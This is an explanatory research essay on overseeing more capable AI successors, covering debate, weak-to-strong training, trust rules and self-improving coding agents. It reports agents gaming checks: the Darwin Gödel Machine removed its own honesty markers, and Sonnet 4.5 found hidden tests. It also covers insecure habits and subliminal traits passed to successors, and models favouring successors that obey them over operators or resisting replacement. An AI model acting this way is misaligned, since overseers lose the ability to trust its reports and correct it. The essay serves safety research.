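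so she needs a statement that survives every reply. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". With polynomially many rounds, optimal play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone can settle only problems in the class P, which it can solve in polynomial time.

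Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice says 78,500, she must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of these must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge makes need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a constant number of queries.

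Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the two debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The setup favoured debate, because the debaters couldn't fake a pixel and the judge wasn't human.

Later tests mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, with some positive results on standard datasets. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains why such tests are hard to interpret. If researchers create the gap in ability by hiding information from the judge, the judge still reasons as well as before. If they use a weaker model as the judge, it may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful signal, or its weaknesses may differ from those of a human facing a much stronger system.

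### When nobody can find the lie

The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob can know that Alice is lying but be unable to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a certain huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which, so he will probably lose. This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which also arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

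In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, now only assigns them probabilities. Alice then chooses one sub-claim to examine further and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses if she is wrong. The last round uses human judgement.

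With four ranges, Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor and give each a 75% chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so she can't expect to profit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always hold a dishonest Alice to a low average payoff without much more computation than she uses. How much more depends heavily on the number of sub-claims she makes at once, because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $q2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. This factor is 16,384 for four sub-claims and about ten billion for ten.

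For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be *stable*. A step is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, if two-thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it is stable with $\rho = 4$. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. For a predecessor, rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one.

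The guarantee for honest provers is also weak. With $d$ levels of argument, their expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4,096 for $\rho = 4$ and five levels. Bob must keep his own errors well below this, and the bound on his work grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. The main theorem also needed repair, because an earlier preprint's definition of stability made the theorem wrong. The result shows that obfuscation needn't defeat debate, but the bounds give little reason to expect training on such small rewards to be practical.

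### A stronger pupil

A weak overseer could also just label answers and train a stronger model on the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, made this a standard way to study the problem. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the overseer was trying to teach without copying all the overseer's mistakes.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the pupil's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the pupil's error is at most 0.20. The bound guarantees no improvement if the pupil trains until it agrees with every label, so the paper advises against training too long. It also finds that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the result. If a teacher always treats the water surface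 as flat, every label contains the same mistake, and the pupil has little evidence that it is a mistake.

### How large should a step be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a general ability rating from the public ranking Chatbot Arena and a separate rating for each role in each game. The last column estimates the overseer's chance of success, with the best number of steps, against a target 400 points stronger in general ability.

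| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | Helps villagers more than the enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge two opposing answers | Helps judges, not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Helps saboteurs more than inspectors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps overseers, not the AI | 9.4% |

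Debate's figure looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The Backdoor Code figure is hard to reconcile with the game results, in which even the strongest saboteurs barely won more than half their games against the weakest inspectors. That estimate presumably extrapolates the fitted lines beyond the models tested.

Engels and colleagues then calculate how many steps a chain should have. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally and the game strongly favours the overseer, so that a Houdini beats an equally able Guard only once in 10,000 games. Crossing a gap of $\Delta$ points in $n$ equal steps then fails with a probability of roughly

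$$\frac{n}{10{,}000}\times 10^{\,\Delta/(400n)}$$

Dividing the gap into more steps makes each step safer but adds more chances to fail. For a gap of 1,000 points, a single step fails about 3% of the time, six steps fail 0.16% of the time and twenty steps fail 0.27% of the time. The failure rate is lowest when each step is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, whatever the total gap.

Splitting the gap into small steps doesn't help if the overseer has only an even chance against an equal. In that case, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed 6% of the time. The chain needs a task that gives the overseer a large advantage over an equal, and dividing the gap can't create that advantage.

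Engels and colleagues played single games and multiplied the estimated chances rather than running whole chains. This assumes that failures are independent. They also instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. The calculation further assumes that a model that loses to its Guard can serve as the next Guard, but being caught deceiving in one game doesn't make a model trustworthy as a Guard in the next.

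### How far to follow an adviser who may be misaligned

If no check is conclusive, the predecessor can only assign a probability to its successor being aligned. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out how to use advice in this situation. The adviser honestly reports its belief with a known probability $\alpha$. Otherwise it may report anything, and the person it advises wants the best average result they can guarantee however it behaves in that case.

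Suppose the operators give a storm a 50% chance, and an honest adviser is always 99% sure whether one is coming. A misaligned adviser reports the opposite of what it believes. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, a report of "99% storm" should raise the operators' estimate only to about 75%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the report should leave their estimate at 50%.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always has a *trust region*. The operators take any report inside the region at face value and replace any report outside it with the closest safe one on its edge. A misaligned adviser would choose extreme reports to do the most damage, because those would move the operators furthest. Limiting how far any report can move a decision therefore limits the damage.

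In their medical example, a doctor has her own evidence about whether a patient is sick, and an AI system reports a probability. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lower edge of the trust region for $\alpha > 1/2$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

and the upper edge is one minus this. With $\alpha$ = 0.75 the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64, so the doctor treats a report of 95% as 64% and combines it with her own evidence. Even with $\alpha$ = 0.99, she caps reports at about 92%.

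An adviser who is probably misaligned can still be useful if there are many possibilities. Suppose one of ten gates is faulty and an aligned adviser knows which. If the probability $\alpha$ that the adviser is aligned is 0.2, and a misaligned adviser names one of the nine sound gates at random, then the named gate is faulty with probability 20% and each of the others with probability about 9%, so the operators should inspect the named gate first. In general, with $n$ possibilities, advice helps when $\alpha$ is above a threshold that lies between $1/n$ and $1/2$.

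When the operators must choose between two actions and have no evidence of their own, the best rule is normally either to follow the adviser completely or to ignore it. Suppose that opening the gate gains 3 on average from the cases where it is right and loses 1 from those where it is wrong. The operators should then follow the adviser if $\alpha$ is above 3/4, and otherwise always open the gate.

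These rules leave the final decision with the person, whereas a predecessor that hands over the gate gives up that decision. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies actual delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown, where the designer limits how often the AI may act and what information it gets. As the designer accepts more risk, the AI should get to decide about people with more certain outcomes as well as those with uncertain ones. *Robust Trust* also requires the operators to know $\alpha$. They would have to judge it from tests and track records, but a misaligned successor may be able to pass the tests and build a good record.

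### Judging in place of proving

Löb's theorem doesn't block any of these methods, because none of them requires the predecessor to prove that its successor reasons soundly. In a debate, the judge checks only the one point the debaters end up disputing. The judge accepts the rest because an able opponent who wanted to win would have attacked any weaker point. This is a form of Vingean reflection based on the debaters' incentives rather than on proof.

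These methods rely on judging being easier than doing, rather than on proof. Irving and colleagues assume this when they suggest training a model to replace the human judge, because they expect that model to need less ability than the debaters. The assumption is plausible for Go, where anyone can count the score. It fails for the huge composite number, where neither debater can show the judge the false step. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors. Even where judging is easier, the judge's verdict is still a proxy, and both debaters search for whatever will win it. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

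The debates also take place mainly during training. Irving and colleagues say that afterwards the system can give its answer or take its action without an opponent. A replacement that argued honestly in every training debate might still choose a dangerous schedule in a storm unlike any it had debated, and no second agent would tell the operators about the motor.

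## What happens when current AI systems help to build their successors?

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes much of the code for its own later versions, though people review that code. AI systems also write training data for one another. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), one Claude model wrote the answers that five other models learned from, and a second Claude model checked those answers.

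Most experiments on self-improving agents cover less than the handover at the reservoir. They keep the same language model throughout and let the system rewrite its *scaffolding*, the instructions, tools and other code around the model. A successor of this kind may do better work than its predecessor, but it still reasons with the same network.

### Test scores in place of proof

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls this requirement impractical and replaces it with evidence from programming tests. The system, which Sakana AI helped to develop, starts with a single coding agent and repeats four steps:

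1. An agent from the archive attempts a set of programming tasks.
2. A language model reads the record of those attempts and proposes a change to the agent, such as a new tool.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent takes the same kind of test, and its score affects how likely it is to become a parent in its turn.

The system sometimes picks a low-scoring parent, because a weak agent may still lead to an interesting one. This keeps several lines of agents going at once.

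The test score is a proxy, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has gamed at least one measure of this kind. The Decoder describes a test in which the system was meant to reduce false claims about using tools. It devised markers that flag an agent for claiming to have run unit tests when it hasn't. But in some cases it removed the markers, which defeats the detector without making the agent more honest. This is causal Goodhart, like clamping the float at the reservoir. The system keeps a full record of its changes, so people can find such an edit later if they look for it.

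A good score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce good successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to measure how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Its designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept. In practice the system has to estimate it, again from benchmark scores.

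### An insecure habit that later versions kept

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could carry a hidden flaw and reinsert it whenever someone rebuilt the compiler from clean source. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a self-modifying coding agent could preserve a flaw in a similar way.

They gave three such agents practice tasks that a program could pass only by skipping a standard security check. Skipping the check was reasonable in those tasks but is dangerous in general. After several generations, they gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, with no reason to skip the check.

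One of the three was Hyperagents, a more general descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that improves itself by rewriting its own standing instructions. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote an instruction to skip the check, and its later versions skipped it in 30 out of 30 solutions. This happened in both of Roesner and Kohno's runs. Two matching runs on clean practice tasks produced no insecure solutions. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which also works by revising instructions, gave the same result.

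The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted because it never built the kind of tool that would have spread the behaviour. Its prompt tells it to propose general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. When Roesner and Kohno changed that prompt, the system became vulnerable with one of the three language models they tried. They think the original protection was accidental, since the designers wrote the prompt to prevent over-specialisation, not for security.

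How long the habit lasted matters more for succession. Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent from each system and let it keep evolving on different tests.

| Further evolution on | Hyperagents | SICA | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Tests written to penalise this habit | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

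The figures count insecure solutions to the ordinary tasks. Only tests designed with the particular flaw in mind made much difference, and they removed the instruction entirely only in Hyperagents. SICA kept a milder version that applied in special cases.

Across the three systems, the habit survived a total of about 19 further generations on the clean tasks. If each generation had a 15% chance of losing the habit, it would last that long only about 5% of the time, so the real chance is probably lower, assuming it is the same for all three systems. The clean tasks neither rewarded nor penalised the habit, so there was no selection pressure against it. A good habit that the tests don't measure should persist in the same way, at least until a change that raises the score happens to remove it.

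SICA sends each proposed change to a committee of three language-model judges, but this review was not much help. In the runs with the model Qwen3.5-397B, all three judges endorsed skipping the check everywhere because doing so raised the score. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposes improvements called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested restricting it. The committee recommended only simpler wording, and the instruction remained unrestricted.

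Roesner and Kohno then added a judge whose only job was security. In the first generation it approved the change, on the grounds that the insecure setting was confined to testing and that the agent would fail without it. In the second it required the check to stay, and all the resulting solutions were safe. A judge that weighs safety against the score can evidently either approve or reject an unsafe change, so Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that disregards the score. The veto would work like the filter on the reservoir's pump and gate, except that it would still depend on a language model to recognise the danger.

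### Traits hidden in training data

A reviewer can read an instruction to skip a security check, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass between models through data that appears unrelated to it. They called this effect *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before this training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

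If this happened in ordinary training, a predecessor could pass on a flaw through any data it wrote, and no one could find the flaw by reading the data. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. *LoRA*, a common training method that takes little compute, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, whose "rank" sets how complex it can be. In the open models they tested, the trait passed on best at a middling rank, which differed by animal, and did not pass on when they trained all the weights.

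The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of replies when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt.

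Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a reliable channel between models. That seems right for the small open models they studied. They couldn't check the result for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its training service works.

The dependence on context is also only partly reassuring. When Nief and colleagues used a different system prompt during training, up to 97.9% of replies mentioned wolves under that prompt, but fewer than 1% did under Qwen's usual one. A predecessor that tested the student only under the usual prompt would have found almost no trace of the trait.

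### What models choose for a successor

Hao and Ho studied a more explicit kind of inheritance by asking language models how to configure their successors. They first trained five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, on what "I" refers to when the model uses it. The five possible answers were its exact weights, the process now running, its whole model family, its goal and its preferences. They trained each model on each answer separately, which produced 25 variants. They used 1,200 short exchanges per answer, which covered only what the model is and when it ends, and filtered out anything that expressed a wish, a plan or a value judgement.

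In one scenario, the model has built a more capable successor at its operator's request and will soon retire. It decides whether the successor should see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's orders above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes orders from the operator. In another, the model prepares training examples that describe what an AI system is. It may use half of them for one kind of self-description, which makes the successor more likely to adopt it.

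| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Model's orders first | Operator's orders | Favours own self-description | Untrained models favour the same one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% | – | – |
| Exact weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% | 0% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% | 6% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% | 13% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% | 36% |
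| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% | 4% |

Variants that identified with something a successor could share, such as a goal, chose continuation almost half the time, up from 4%. This change is striking because nothing in the training expressed a choice or a wish about successors, although the definition of the model family mentioned them. Each figure is an average over the five models.

The scenario's text doesn't support Hao and Ho's claim that these models made the successor their continuation against the operator's instruction. The operator asks for a successor and leaves its configuration to the model. The continuation option doesn't specify whose orders the successor will take, so a continuation might be perfectly obedient. Only the option that puts the model's orders first clearly takes authority away from the operator, and no group of variants chose it more than 17% of the time.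 That is still worrying in a system meant to hand over power, especially as the untrained models never chose it.

The results on self-description are stronger, but they aren't about goals, because the scenario states that the successor's goals and preferences will stay the same whatever the model decides. The untrained models already favoured descriptions in terms of goals 36% of the time, so training accounts for only about half of the 77% in that row.

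A third scenario comes closer to goal preservation. The model is the last system with, for example, its present preferences, and can give the successor either those preferences or different ones. In 94% to 98% of cases, the variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences passed on what they identified with. Hao and Ho take this as evidence that a model uses its successor to continue itself.

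I doubt the result shows this, because the untrained models also passed on their preferences 98% of the time. Hao and Ho also asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated system. The same variants kept that system's family, goal or preferences 80% to 93% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for the three models' own successors. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from models leaving settings alone when nobody has given them a reason to make changes.

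What a model identified with also affected whether it would accept being replaced. Hao and Ho proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to another system. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time if the other system was identical, but only 18% if it was unrelated. Models without this training approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. A predecessor that identifies with its weights might therefore accept a copy of itself but resist a replacement that its operators had deliberately made different.

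Training affected the models differently, which the averages don't show. When Hao and Ho proposed an extra copy that would bring no practical benefit, average approval rose from 15% in the untrained models to between 42% and 53% in the trained variants whose "I" could exist in several places. Gemma's approval fell from 69% to 12% or less, while the other four models, which had approved at most 3% of the time before training, became more willing to be copied.

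### Values in an instruction file

A predecessor can also leave its successors written guidance on how to work. In most self-improvement experiments, the score determines which changes count as progress, but an agent still decides whether to rewrite a program or adjust it, and when to give up on an idea. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested whether a short statement of values affects these decisions.

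In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour. The agent started each session with no memory of the last and had only the saved code and notes and a file of instructions. The file contained one of four statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The *openness* statement, for example, told the agent to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe adjustment, and the *conservation* statement was its opposite. One control group received no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six programming tasks and scored the results on data that the agent never saw.

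Across all the tasks, a randomly chosen openness run beat a randomly chosen run without values about 69% of the time, and a randomly chosen conservation run did so about 37% of the time. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run, but on the game 2048 the two groups performed almost equally. The statements also changed the programs' size, complexity and choice of algorithms.

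The conservation statement lowered scores, so anyone who ran several versions and kept the highest-scoring one would tend to discard the version with cautious instructions, without ever deciding that caution was bad. A predecessor that wants cautious successors could have its instructions dropped in this way.

Liang and colleagues chose the values, edited statements that a language model had drafted, and restored them at the start of every session, so their main experiment doesn't show an agent passing on values of its own. When they let the agent revise its values in a variation, the differences in performance shrank, with the best groups doing worse and the worst doing better. This might mean that the agents moved away from their starting values, but similar scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

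### Measuring drift

If goals can change over a series of updates, a predecessor needs a way to detect the change. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index". It compares each new answer with the model's first answer to the same question, and combines differences in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical pattern into one number. When the index passes a threshold, the system stops making changes.

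They tried this on 189 tasks with the language model Qwen3-8B, which revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. Code quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on their scale, and mathematical reasoning rose by a similar amount, but truthfulness rose only from 0.678 to 0.704. The average drift was 0.335, below the threshold of 0.44. Since the system halts any run that passes the threshold, the average was unlikely to be far above it.

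Despite its name, the index measures how much the text has changed, which is different from a change of goal. If the reservoir program's advice changed from "keep the gate open" to "keep the gate shut", most of the words and the whole layout would stay the same. Yet replacing a wrong answer with a correct one might count as considerable drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model is already misaligned, measuring distance from it may not reveal the problem.

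Sahoo and colleagues also seem to have revised prompts and answers without retraining the model, so little in their experiment could inherit a changed goal. They say that self-improvement without their safeguards would probably drift more, but they didn't test this. Their paper gives the share of tasks that settled down within 20 rounds as 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another. I wouldn't rely on it for much beyond the observation that truthfulness was harder to improve than code.

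Pu and colleagues surveyed research on self-improving systems in October 2026 and found that when a system revises the procedure by which it improves itself, researchers mostly measure whether it becomes more capable. Researchers seldom check in the same experiment whether it still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene. Pu and colleagues also discuss another survey, which found limited evidence about whether people can repair a successor and then let it keep improving.

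Pu and colleagues recommend a comparison that would help separate these effects. Researchers would apply the old and new improvement procedures separately to the same version of a system, on the same budget. If only the system improved with the new procedure later broke its constraints, that procedure would be the likely cause. With a single chain of versions, researchers can't tell whether the procedure, the tasks or the extra computing time was responsible.

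### Would a system do this unprompted?

Hao and Ho's models chose from a short list in a single reply, with no tools and no successor to train. The results show that a few hundred kilobytes of text about what a model is can change its stated preferences about choices the text never describes. They don't show that a model would think of these options itself, or carry them out over weeks of work while engineers watched. Hao and Ho make the same point, and they trained each variant only once.

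Some of the change in gpt-oss-120b may come from a new willingness to answer questions about itself. Before training, it declined to choose in 42% of its replies to the scenario about continuation, and Hao and Ho left those replies out of the percentages. After training, it chose at least 90% of the time.

There is better evidence that systems game their tests without being prompted. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes looked through a project's version history and found the hidden tests and a reference solution. They closed the gap and reported it to the Hyperagents team, who confirmed it. The weaker models used in Hyperagents hadn't exploited the gap, so in this case greater ability made a flawed test less reliable. The Darwin Gödel Machine also removed its own markers without being prompted.

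Neither case involves a system trying to give its successor a goal. The insecure habit reached later versions through ordinary selection on a bad set of tests. A predecessor should probably worry about this route first, since it can happen even if no system has a preference about its successors.

A more direct test of Hao and Ho's idea seems feasible. Researchers could ask the same variants to write training data for a small successor, with a clear instruction that the successor must follow the operator, and then examine how it behaves. They could repeat the task with a successor for an unrelated system. If the variants disobeyed the instruction only for their own successors, habit and the wording of a list would be much less plausible explanations.

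### What the theory predicts and nobody has tested

These systems rely on tests, judges and scores. None of them tries to prove that its successor reasons soundly, so neither their successes nor their failures are evidence for or against the Löbian obstacle. The failure Roesner and Kohno found was a failure of testing, and it would have happened in the same way if Löb's theorem were false.

The theory of Goodhart's law predicts that if extremal Goodhart can set in abruptly, a clean record over ten generations is weak evidence about the hundredth. Researchers could test this with present systems. The runs described here lasted between 4 and about 22 generations. Pu and colleagues mention an experiment in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness on an outside measure fell. But nobody in these studies plotted an independent measure against the number of candidates searched,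 as Gao and colleagues did for reward models. Without such a curve, a predecessor can't tell how many generations to run before stopping.

The results on self-modification are harder to test. Tětek and colleagues calculated growing losses for slightly imperfect planners, but these are a worst case, and measuring them would require long chains of decisions whose true values researchers know. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers an agent that judges the future by its present goal. A statement of values in an instruction file isn't a goal in this sense, because an agent can treat it as advice for getting a higher score and would then have strong reason to edit the statement.

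The largest omission is a real difference in ability between predecessor and successor. In the three coding systems the language model stays the same, so the predecessor can understand a new version about as well as it understands itself. Hao and Ho's scenario mentions a far more capable successor, but that successor exists only in the prompt. A better experiment would have a weak model approve or reject the changes a much stronger model proposes making to itself, over many generations, and would judge success by a measure hidden from both models.
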